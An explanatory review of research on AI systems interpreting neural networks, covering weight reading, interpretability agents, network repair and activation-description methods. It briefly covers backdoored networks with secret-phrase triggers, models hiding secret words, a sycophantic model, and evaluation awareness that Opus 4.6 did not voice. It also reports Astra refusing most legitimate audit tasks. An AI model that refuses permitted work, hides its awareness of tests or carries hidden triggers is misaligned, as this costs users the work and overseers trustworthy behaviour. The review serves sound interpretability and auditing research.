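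Rare responses are a similar problem. The 60,000 excerpts in the 2023 project contained 3.84 million tokens, so the team would most likely have missed a second function that a neuron performed only once in a hundred million tokens. Such a function could still matter to an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour, because a network might behave dangerously only in unusual circumstances.

Even a complete list of what activates a neuron would leave out how the neuron affects the rest of the network. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023, using the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. Later layers might use its output to capitalize the next word or to count sentences. Cammarata has moved towards the same view. He used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now finds it more useful to ask what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it keeps out.

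## What can today's models read from raw weights without running the network?

Labels based on activations miss anything a network does only on inputs that nobody tried. The weights determine that behaviour too, so an interpreter that could read them directly wouldn't need to find the input that triggers it. An auditor could also inspect a suspicious network without running it.

General-purpose language models can already read a little from raw weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post published on 2 November 2026 by Rikiya Takehi and three co-authors at MIT, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what a small network did from a printout of its weights. Other researchers soon repeated the experiments on new networks with stricter controls, and found that the models do get information from the numbers but often rely on memory to interpret it.

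### The MIT experiments

Takehi's team printed each network's weights as rows of numbers, one row per input, and asked Astra in plain language what the network was trained to do. In two of the reading experiments, Astra had no tools, so it couldn't run the network or any other code.

One of these used four networks of about 17,000 weights that played simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Astra named all four games without a list to choose from. The other used three networks of 23,824 weights that turned random noise into pictures of circles, squares or triangles. Astra identified all three shapes but drew them as outlines, although the networks produced filled ones.

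These networks are tiny. A language model with a trillion weights has about 60 million times as many as one of the game-playing networks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) notes that most of the post's experiments report only one to four attempts, with no stated rules for grading the answers.

The game prompt also gave Astra a lot of help. The networks receive the game as a 10×10 grid, with a separate copy of the grid, called a channel, for each kind of object. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* notes that the prompt specified which channel held the player, the moving objects, the rewards and the obstacles. Astra could therefore match each row of numbers to a square and a kind of object before reading any of them.

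### What the first layer gives away

Goworek and colleagues, at the UK's Alan Turing Institute, repeated both experiments in a three-day sprint. They showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each of the four game networks three times, and the 12 correct answers out of 12 come from these trials. On the shape networks, Astra was right 9 times out of 9 and Opus 8 times. When the team shuffled the weights within each layer, both models did no better than chance. A model guessing from the prompt would have done equally well on shuffled weights, so Astra and Opus must have been using the weights.

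DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified 11 of 28 networks, but it did about as well on shuffled ones in the same control, so it was probably guessing. It answered "Pac-Man" for 7 of 8 shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

People can get much the same information as Astra from a simple picture. Each input feeds 32 units in the first layer, so it has 32 outgoing weights. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$, their combined size is

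$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} w_{ij}^2}$$

The blogger Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code can calculate these sizes and colour the board to match. Goworek and colleagues made heatmaps this way. In the player's channel, Breakout's paddle shows up as a dark row at the bottom and Pong's as a column. Pac-Man's maze and the strip where Freeway's chicken crosses the road are also visible.

The heatmaps work because of how training changes the weights. In its simplest form, a training step changes a first-layer weight by

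$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta \, x_i \, \delta_j$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $x_i$ is the input, and $\delta_j$ is how much the error depends on unit $j$. Breakout's paddle never leaves the bottom row, so in the player's channel the inputs for all other rows are always 0. Their weights never change from the small random values they started with. The heatmap is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object appeared during training. It says much less about what the network does when it sees them. A network trained to avoid the ball would probably have a similar heatmap, because its paddle would move along the same row.

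### Three new games

Someone who recognises a famous game's layout can name the game without knowing how the network plays it. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on Whac-A-Mole and two games of their own design, and asked Astra about each three times, to test whether it could read more than the layout.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| The player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, which patrols the bottom row and fires upwards | The goal on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | The spaceship fires the hazards |
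| Whac-A-Mole: the player walks to a mole in one of nine holes and hits it with the "no-op" (do nothing) action | The nine holes, and that some contain something dangerous | "No-op" hits the mole |
| The player is stuck on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets | The single row and, in one run of three, that "up" and "down" fire | A missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player |

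Astra did read the layout from the weights. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for 10 million steps instead of a billion, had learned to use only six holes. Astra identified the correct six but mistook the game for a treasure hunt. In the fully trained network, it found all nine holes and named the game in every run.

When the rules didn't fit a familiar game, Astra tended to name one anyway. It called the asteroid game Frogger all three times, even though it had correctly described a player that descends past moving hazards to reach a moving target.

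Astra's best reasoning came in one run on the shooting game. It noticed that the player never left its row, yet "up" and "down" had strong, specialised weights. It concluded that they must do something other than move the player, and suggested that they fired at targets above and below. It gave this answer 64% confidence. In the other two runs, it thought the targets were things to catch.

Astra couldn't have read some of what it missed from the weights, because they determine which action the network picks but not what that action does in the game. An interpreter could at most discover that the network picks "no-op" when it reaches a mole, and then guess why. But Astra got this wrong too, thinking that the player avoided "no-op", which had the lowest bias (a constant that a unit adds to its total whatever the input). To correct this, Astra would have had to follow the weights from a mole's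 square through two middle layers to the output. An auditor would need the same skill to predict what a network will do.

### Atari games without a board

In a replication without a board game, Kundu used four networks that play Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory. The order of those bytes has nothing to do with positions on the screen. Each network has 13,586 weights, 128 inputs and 18 possible actions, so its size doesn't reveal which game it plays. Kundu gave Opus 5.5 the weights as text, without tools or a list of games, and fixed the grading rules in advance.

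Opus named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It got Pong and Freeway right all five times and Breakout four times, but never Ms. Pac-Man. It also identified both untrained networks that Kundu included as controls.

In Freeway, where the chicken has to go up, Opus noticed that every action involving "up" had a large positive bias. For Pong and Breakout, it found the bytes with the largest outgoing weights and matched them to memory addresses it remembered. Byte 99, for example, holds the horizontal position of the ball in Breakout. Kundu checked the weights and a published map of the console's memory, and Opus was right about both. Opus found the important bytes by reading the weights, but it needed to have seen such a map to name them. With Ms. Pac-Man, Opus again found the bytes that stood out but remembered no map that fitted them. Its confidence in its wrong answers for that game never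 exceeded 30%.

Opus did worse when the shape of the network suggested an answer. Kundu trained four networks on standard control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot), driving a car up a hill (MountainCar) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Kundu added dummy inputs and actions to give the networks the same shape, but accidentally chose the shape of a LunarLander network. Opus answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then tried a different shape, but it matched another benchmark, which Opus named in 21 of 28 attempts.

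Opus reached its few correct answers through some good reasoning. In one MountainCar network, it saw an input with weights of up to 17 when no other input had any above 0.8. It reasoned that the input must have a tiny range and identified it as the car's speed, which never exceeds 0.07. In an Acrobot network, it reasoned that training never changes the weights of an unused input, looked for rows that still had the pattern of their starting values, and counted six inputs in use. The heatmaps rely on the same fact, but Opus applied it without a picture. In the second version of the experiment, Opus was right all seven times it mentioned unused inputs and wrong all 21 times it didn't. It could do the analysis, but usually gave the familiar answer without trying.

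The same thing happened with Kundu's own shape-drawing networks. Opus identified the square and triangle networks in four of five attempts each, but every time it mistook the circle network for one that draws handwritten digits. In one attempt it noted that the strongest units seemed to trace a ring, but still answered "digits".

### Real patterns, remembered meanings

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* has the clearest test of how much of the answer comes from memory. It gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network. In the standard order of a CIFAR-10 network's ten outputs, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Opus found this split in the output weights and named the classes correctly.

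The study then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus found the split in its new place, so it must have read the split from the weights. But it still named the classes according to the standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. It labeled the car and truck outputs as deer and horses. If Opus had followed the weights back to what the network detects in an image, the new order wouldn't have mattered.

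Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Opus said with 70% confidence that it classified animal photos. Opus had correctly found a feature that responds to green and favours output 4, but concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when it meant "trees".

Most of these results come from single runs, and Opus had no calculator. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader, and according to its reply, Opus looked closely only at the first and last layers.

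But smaller networks can be just as hard. *Mixed Signals* (Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza, 2026) used networks with only 2,730 weights, far fewer than the MIT game players. Each network uses EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, to tell open eyes from closed ones, left fist movements from right ones, or movements of both fists from movements of both feet. Language models had to pick each network's task from six candidates, so guessing would be right 17% of the time.

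Opus scored 0% in 18 runs without the electrode names and 22% in 18 runs with them. It usually recognised the dataset from the electrode layout and the recording rate, then picked the dataset's best-known task regardless of the weights. GLM-5.3 had the highest score, 33%, but it also scored 29% on control networks that had no task to find, so it was probably guessing too.

Varam and colleagues also planted faults in healthy EEG networks and asked the models to repair them. The models could analyse the weights with Python, but in some runs they could not test the network. In those runs, Opus and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repaired the faults that left unusual numbers in the weights, such as a filter multiplied by 20. No model repaired a network in which the team had swapped the two outputs or the left and right electrodes. The weights in such a network all look normal, but swapping the outputs reverses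 every answer. The thermostat network's objective similarly depended on a single sign.

Materials science offers less evidence. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, Alvi and Arróyave (2026) had language models write small networks that predict the properties of alloys and crystals. The best of these networks ranked alloys better than simple rules of thumb did, but the paper calls its attempts at reading and editing existing networks "less successful". The language models could write a network only when its inputs had names, such as the fraction of aluminium in an alloy. Many networks that materials researchers train have unnamed inputs, so the language models have much less to relate the weights to.

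### Networks that an AI wrote

Language models are much better at reading networks that another language model wrote. Takehi's team gave Astra the rules and source code of Breakout and asked it to write the weights of a network that plays the game, in a single reply without tools. The network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same design that the team had trained for 500 million steps. Goworek and colleagues think the trained network was a weak baseline, but they reproduced the main result. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs. Its networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout did about as well, so Astra wasn't copying a network it had seen.

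The team then asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate one of these networks back into Python code. The team let the models use code to analyse the weights but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Both finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested.

The translation worked so well because the network was already a program in another form. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle to that column, and the bricks have no effect on what the network does.

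The large weights, up to 1,000, also help. As a simplified example, suppose a unit subtracts the paddle's column from the column where the ball will land, replaces negative results with 0, and adds the result to the score for "move right" with a weight of 1,000. If the ball will land one column to the right of the paddle, the unit adds 1,000 to that score. If the ball will land on the paddle or to its left, the unit adds nothing. A reader can turn this directly into the line of code "if the ball will land to the right, move right". In a network trained on the game, nearly all the weights are in use and their median size is 0.08. A decision there can be the sum of many small contributions, with no single unit corresponding to a line of code.

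Translating such a network takes less skill than writing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model whose own Breakout network scored 14, translated Astra's network without error. Astra and Opus also translated Sol's network exactly, including its mistakes.

This method depends on having a program to write into the weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no short set of rules. Its networks were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%, and an ordinary trained network gets 97%. People train large networks mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to program, so the perfect score on Breakout is weak evidence of how well a model could read those networks.

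### Is this superhuman?

The title of the MIT post says that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Matthew Honnibal, one of several critics Goworek and colleagues cite, objects that the word covers very different experiments. Only three of the eight experiments use raw weights alone, and Astra could run Python in all the experiments on language models. Goedecke titled his reply "LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights". Neel Nanda called the work a "cool paper", but thinks it shows that Astra is surprisingly good at old-school interpretability research, not that it does anything "spooky".

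"Natively" fairly describes some of what Astra did. It worked out the layout of a game from about 17,000 printed numbers without a calculator. A person would struggle to do this from the same printout, but could see the same layout with a few lines of code. Goedecke is right so far about what an interpreter can learn from these networks. Goworek and colleagues invite readers to guess the new games from the heatmaps but report no human scores, so the comparison with people remains informal.

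Nanda's description fits the evidence best. When the models succeeded, they looked for large weights, unused inputs and patterns of signs, which human researchers can also look for. None of the tool-free experiments revealed a kind of structure that people had missed.

But these abilities are new and have improved quickly. In tests by Goworek and colleagues, Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Opus 5, from July 2026, identified 28 of 29 game and shape networks. Kimi, an open-weight model, improved from identifying 6 of 12 games to 11 of 12 in one generation.

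Even a model small enough to run on a laptop can interpret some raw weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) tried one of the MIT examples on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Varam and colleagues report that the model named three of the four games. In a larger test by Goworek and colleagues, the same model was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

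Most of this progress is on famous games, where a model can recall the game's name from its layout. The new games are a better measure of whether models understand what a network does, but the team tested only Astra and Qwen on them. Qwen found the grid of holes in Whac-A-Mole in 3 of 10 runs and never described any of the three games accurately.

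## How much more can an AI learn when it can compute and run experiments?

Human researchers usually work out what a network does by writing code, running the network on inputs they choose, and changing parts of it to see what happens. They rarely do it just by reading the weights. AI systems also learn far more when they can run code and experiments than when they can only read the weights. In the most careful test so far, an AI that could run experiments didn't need to see the weights.

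### From labels to experiments

An interpretability agent is a language model that can run code on the network it is studying. It repeatedly forms a hypothesis about some part of the network, tests it with inputs or interventions that could prove it wrong, and revises it based on the results. For example, if the agent suspects that a neuron detects citrus fruit, it can write sentences about lemons, lemon-yellow cars and vinegar, and check which ones activate the neuron.

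Researchers first tested such agents on artificial problems. FIND (2023) is a collection of functions with known correct descriptions, and an agent has to describe each function by querying it. According to *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the agent inferred much of a function's structure but described its overall behaviour better than its local details. For instance, it might notice that a function rises but miss a short stretch where it falls. In MAIA (2024), a model that handles both text and images used tools to experiment on real vision networks. It could generate and edit pictures to find out what a neuron responds to.

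*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, an agent that starts with a guess about what a language model's feature responds to. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model, and scores the guess on seven measures. It then uses the weakest scores to revise the guess, up to four times. In one case, the first guess was that a feature responded to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responded to informal French. In another, two unrelated explanations did about equally well, and the agent reported that the feature was polysemantic.

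Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised explanation beat the first guess for 79% of features when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% on Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% on GPT-4o mini. But each first guess was compared with up to four revisions, and ranking five explanations at random would put a revision first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the first guess ranked first for 34% to 39% of features, more often than any single revision. The loop can fix a bad label, as it did with the French feature, but the win rates don't show that it usually does.

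The agent can also search for features instead of explaining a given one. It takes groups of prompts and looks for components that are much more active on one group than on the others. In a model with most of its weights held at zero, it found neurons that Gao and colleagues had identified by hand. The search needs prompts already sorted into groups, so it can only find features for distinctions that a person or the agent has already thought of.

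### Does the agent need the weights?

Much of the excitement about GPT-6 Astra came from the idea that it can read weights. Liu and Yang tested whether its success depended on seeing the weights or on the ability to calculate. They simulated patients with a bleed around the brain and trained networks to predict who would die within a month. In most of the networks, they planted a relationship between the risk of death and invented laboratory values, so Astra could not have guessed it from medical knowledge.

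One planted relationship was a threshold. A laboratory value $l_3$, which ranged from 0 to 10, changed the log-odds of death by

$$0.9 \max(l_3 - 6,\ 0)$$

A value of 5 therefore has no effect, and a value of 9 adds 2.7, which makes the odds of death about 15 times higher. The other relationship was an interaction, where the risk rose only if two laboratory values were both high. Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula that reproduced its predictions. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if the formula showed it in the right direction and with at least half its actual strength.

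| Weights in the network | No tools, weights in the prompt | Calculator with the weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 6 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 2,817 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
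| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Astra read the small networks without tools. When Liu and Yang rearranged the units of two of them and flipped half the signs without changing the predictions, Astra found the same relationships at almost the same strength. It became unreliable at 3,457 weights. It wrote that it couldn't carry out its planned calculations, so it worked out how the network responds near one typical patient, aged 60 with every laboratory value at 5, and extended that response in straight lines. A straight-line formula gives each value the same effect whatever the others are, so it can't contain an interaction. In three attempts on the same interaction, Astra's estimates ranged from zero to 2.4 times its strength in the network.

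The calculator was a tool that could only run Python code. With it, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. Runs typically took 13 minutes.

In 18 of those 60 runs, the calculator did not contain the weights. Astra could only ask for the network's prediction for any patient it made up, which is black-box access. It did just as well. If reading weights were the source of Astra's advantage, hiding them should have made it worse. What it needed was enough computation to ask the right questions. Four predictions are enough to reveal an interaction:

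$$f(8,8) - f(8,2) - f(2,8) + f(2,2)$$

Here $f$ is the predicted log-odds for given levels of the two laboratory values, with everything else about the patient held fixed. The result is zero if the two values act separately and about 1.6 for the interaction that Liu and Yang built into their simulation.

Astra was also good at a task closer to a real audit. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. With the calculator, Astra found this group in all six runs, including three in which it didn't have the weights. A short script that tried every combination of up to three characteristics found the group in under a second, although it put the age cutoff at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang knew what kind of group to look for when they wrote the script, while Astra had to design its own search.

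With a one-sentence instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. The refusals stopped after Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to pick the most defensible reading and carry on. A test without such an instruction could badly underestimate an AI interpreter's ability.

### Behaviour too rare to find by querying

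The planted relationships were easy to reach from outside. About 40% of the simulated patients were above the threshold, and even the women farmers over 65 made up 4% of them. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction $p$ of inputs and an agent tries $n$ inputs at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a network misbehaves on $p$ = 4% of inputs, a hundred random queries have a 98% chance of finding at least one of them. If it misbehaves on one input in a billion, a hundred queries have a one in ten million chance, and the agent would need about three billion for a 95% chance. An agent can need fewer queries if partial matches also change the output, because it can use them to guide its search. But if an attacker has trained the network to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, the outputs may look normal until the whole phrase appears, even though the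 weights must contain something that detects it.

This is the best remaining argument for access to the weights. Liu and Yang's result doesn't weaken it, because none of their networks had such a behaviour. But an AI may be unable to extract that information from the weights. Astra, for example, recognised that a language model had been poisoned but never found the trigger.

Access to the weights also helps when queries are limited. Liu and Yang cite a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which Claude Opus 5.5, without a calculator, examined small networks for planning radiotherapy. It identified a planted flaw in 16 of 18 networks from the weights, and did worse when it had only a limited number of queries.

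### Calculating with the weights

An agent with a computer can also do calculations on the weights without running the network. Kundu recounts that Takehi's team at MIT gave Astra three language models with about 7.2 million weights each. The team had removed the parts that turn text into activations and activations back into text, so Astra could not run the models on text. It still listed exactly the attention heads that the team had measured as copying heads. If a text contains "qx" and then another "q", a copying head uses the earlier "qx" to make "x" more likely to come next.

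Kundu's replication with Opus 5.5 shows how an AI can find these heads. Opus multiplied the two matrices that determine what a head reads and what it writes. If the product has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), it turns the vector (1, 0) into (2, 0), so the head strengthens whatever it reads. If the rows are (0, 2) and (2, 0), the same vector becomes (0, 2), which could stand for a different character. Opus also multiplied matrices from different layers to check whether an earlier head supplied the information that a copying head needs. It named the main copying head in all 15 runs, often along with a few weaker ones.

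Kundu's prompt didn't suggest this method, but Elhage and colleagues had published it in 2021, and Opus used one of their technical terms in every run. Its background knowledge also misled it. Copying heads rely on other heads that look at the previous character. Opus assumed that these are always in the first layer, so in a model trained on Python code it never found the strongest one, which was in the third layer. It also thought that all three models had learned English, when one had learned Python and another Japanese in Roman letters.

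In the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez says that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training included people's earlier experiments of this kind. The copying heads fit that explanation, because people had already published the method. Applying it to 7 million weights without being told to is still useful, and an AI could do the same for every head in a large model.

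Experiments can reveal what calculations on the weights miss. Takehi's team also gave Astra two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, one of which had been made sycophantic. Astra failed to identify the sycophantic version in all four attempts from the weights alone. When it could write prompts and see which words each attention head attended to, it was right about all three pairs it examined. Opus did better in Kundu's version, where it was right in six of six runs with or without experiments. But it named heads that clearly attended more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model, when tested on new prompts, only if it had run experiments. The heads it named from the weights alone didn't show this difference, though Opus had claimed that they copied the suggestion, which the test didn't measure.

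### Repairing Qwen

In the MIT team's most ambitious experiment, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba. The model can reason at length before it answers, but in this "thinking" mode it tends to repeat itself until it reaches its token limit. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens and only 7.9% were right.

Astra could analyse the weights in Python and test its edits on 50 batches of practice problems. It traced the looping to a single direction in activation space that neurons in layers 15 and 19 write to. It changed the outgoing weights of 64 neurons in each of those layers, a total of 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The score rose to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%. This took a lot of experimenting. The successful session lasted about 20 hours, according to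 the Russian business magazine Инк, and with 10 or 25 batches Astra never got the score above 14.1%.

The edit reduced Qwen's looping and probably taught it little or no maths. Gemma 3 270M rarely loops, and its score barely moved from 6.8% when Astra tried to improve it. Turning thinking mode off is a much simpler way to stop Qwen from looping, and *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) measured 41.0% for the unedited model with thinking off. Astra's edited model scores higher than that, but it uses an average of about 22,000 tokens per problem.

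Kundu gave Opus the same model and the same number of practice batches, and Opus raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% with a completely different edit. It left layers 15 and 19 alone and changed the last step, where the model turns its activations into a score $z_i$ for each possible next token. The model then picks a token at random, with probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

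The user sets the temperature $T$. At a higher temperature, a model picks unlikely tokens more often, which helps it break out of a loop. Part of Opus's edit shrank all the token scores. Multiplying them by 0.6, for example, has the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1. This part alone raised the model's score to between 20.9% and 22.1%, about a third of the gain. In an earlier check, Kundu had got 19.6% from the unedited model by setting the temperature to 1. The rest of Opus's edit changed the token scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the thinking.

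*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) blocks this shortcut with software that rejects any edit to the output layer or the scaling step before it, and any edit that only multiplies a whole matrix by a constant. Syed reports that one of the AI editors still raised a model's MATH-500 score by 29 points by changing 1,023 weights.

Syed then stopped the loops without any AI editor. He had Qwen solve practice problems with thinking off and kept its correct answers. He used the gradient, which measures how much the error depends on each weight, to choose the 140 weights that mattered most for producing those answers, and trained only those. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, this raised the score in thinking mode from 15.4% to 39.0%, compared with about 19% for Astra's edit. Training ten times as many weights raised the score to 42.9%, and two minutes of training on 50 examples was enough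 for an edit of that size. Astra's edit did better when the limit was 32,768 tokens, scoring 52.1% in Syed's tests, compared with 46.7% for the best of his own edits.

### Does a successful repair show understanding?

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an AI may use search rather than understanding to find an edit that raises a benchmark score. The Qwen repairs support this concern, because three edits in different parts of the network stopped the same loops. A working edit is therefore weak evidence that its author has found the cause. The location of Astra's edit is even weaker evidence. When Syed trained 1,398 randomly chosen weights, the loops continued, but training 139,750 random weights, about as many as Astra changed, worked as well as training carefully chosen ones.

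There is better evidence that Astra found something real. Syed measured how strongly the 64 neurons in each layer write to Astra's direction, and it was 40% to 56% more on texts where Qwen looped than on texts it finished. But the MIT team's description of the edit, that it subtracts this direction, isn't quite right. If $W$ holds the neurons' outgoing weights and $u$ is the direction, with length 1, the edited weights are

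$$W' = W - 6\,u u^{\mathsf T} W$$

Subtracting $u u^{\mathsf T} W$ once would remove the component that the neurons write along $u$. Subtracting it six times multiplies that component by −5, so neurons that wrote 0.1 along $u$ now write −0.5. Astra may have found the 6 by trying different values, which is a reasonable way to tune a repair but doesn't require knowing why the repair works.

The effect of Astra's edit depends on the model's input, while Syed's edits mostly act as a constant push in the first three layers. With both edits and Syed's at half strength, Qwen scored 62.2%, ten points more than with Astra's alone. Syed chose half strength from three options using the test problems themselves, so the true figure may be a little lower. He suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and that his own makes the model stop once it is done.

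An AI can also diagnose a fault correctly and then correct the network's behavior without repairing what the network learned. Kundu gave Opus a network that was supposed to drive a car up a hill but always pushed right, so the car never built up enough speed. Opus saw from the weights that the output for "push right" was always the highest. Its five edits wrote a textbook rule, "push in the direction you are already moving", into a few units and overrode the rest, which got the car to the top in at least 99.9% of attempts. Opus also found the fault in a network that made a lunar lander hover and never come down. It then rebuilt from memory the landing program that comes with the simulator, and its best edit landed the craft between the flags 85.6% of the time. For these fixes, Opus used its knowledge of how to drive the car and land the craft, and it needed to know very little about how the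 trained networks worked.

People can read the edits an AI writes on purpose, which is an advantage over training. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), frontier models edited the weights of weaker models to teach them new tasks. The edited models were about as accurate as models trained in the ordinary way on the same examples. But in most runs the editor had written a direction that represented the task into the weights, where a checker could find it.

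Predicting what an edit will do before anyone tries it is a stricter test of an AI's understanding. Liu and Yang cite work by Singh which found that reading the raw weights helped little with such predictions. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks that involve reading, fixing and writing weights. In some tasks, no choice of weights could achieve the requested edit. The best models could read small networks and write working controllers without running them, but they could not reliably patch language models, or tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

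## Can a model be trained to translate another model's internals into language?

General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra read a network's internals as printed numbers or analyse them with code. Researchers can instead train a language model to describe the internals, using many samples paired with correct descriptions. They don't have to tell the trained model which numbers to look at.

Most models trained to describe another model's internals work on activations rather than weights, because correct descriptions of activations are easier to obtain. If a network is processing a film review, its activations probably contain information about whether the review is positive, which anyone can check by reading the text.

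### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers that answer any question about a network's activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the subject network. Its prompt contains a question in plain English and a row of placeholder tokens. Early in the oracle's forward pass, software adds one of the subject network's activations to each placeholder:

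$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, $v$ is the activation it has to interpret, and the double bars mean length. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 200, the formula shrinks $v$ twentyfold before adding it. The oracle then answers the question without seeing the text the subject network was processing.

The million or so training examples are of three kinds. Some ask about an instruction the subject network received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others ask yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a statement is true. The rest ask the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. These need no labels, since any text supplies its own answers.

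For a quite different test, the team used 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, in which the model hints at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that follow a hidden instruction, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. But on one of the three kinds of secret in these tests, a black-box trick did better by making the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

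An oracle could also get answers right by reconstructing the input text and answering from that. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models six facts about each of 100 invented people, then gave them prompts containing only a person's name. Asked for that person's favourite food or sport, the oracles were right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Untrained copies of the open models scored about 5%. So the oracles recover some information that is only in the weights, but not most of it. The open models themselves got over 80% of such questions right when asked directly, though direct questions don't help when a model withholds the answer.

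Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong. An oracle also produces an answer when it has little information to base one on, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. Its answers don't explain how the subject network works.

### Training without an answer key

Somebody has to know the right answer to train an oracle on a question. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders remove most of that requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the subject network together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for an accurate result, which the team measures as

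$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the real activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't depend on whether people can understand the description. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the source texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to focus on what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This step alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. So the method does use example descriptions, but they are Claude's guesses, and nobody checked them against the activations.

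The best evidence for the descriptions comes from cases the team could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and in one case before the prompt gave any obvious hint of it. The team suspected that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their answers had not, and then found such data.

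Editing a description can also change what the model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, the model's instructions said that even numbers earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. This result is more convincing than the rabbit one, because the edit didn't contain the answer the team wanted. But the model's behaviour here was sensitive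 to small changes in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed such signs for more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. No one can directly check what the model believed, but the signs tended to become rarer when the team made the prompts more realistic, as they should if the descriptions track something real.

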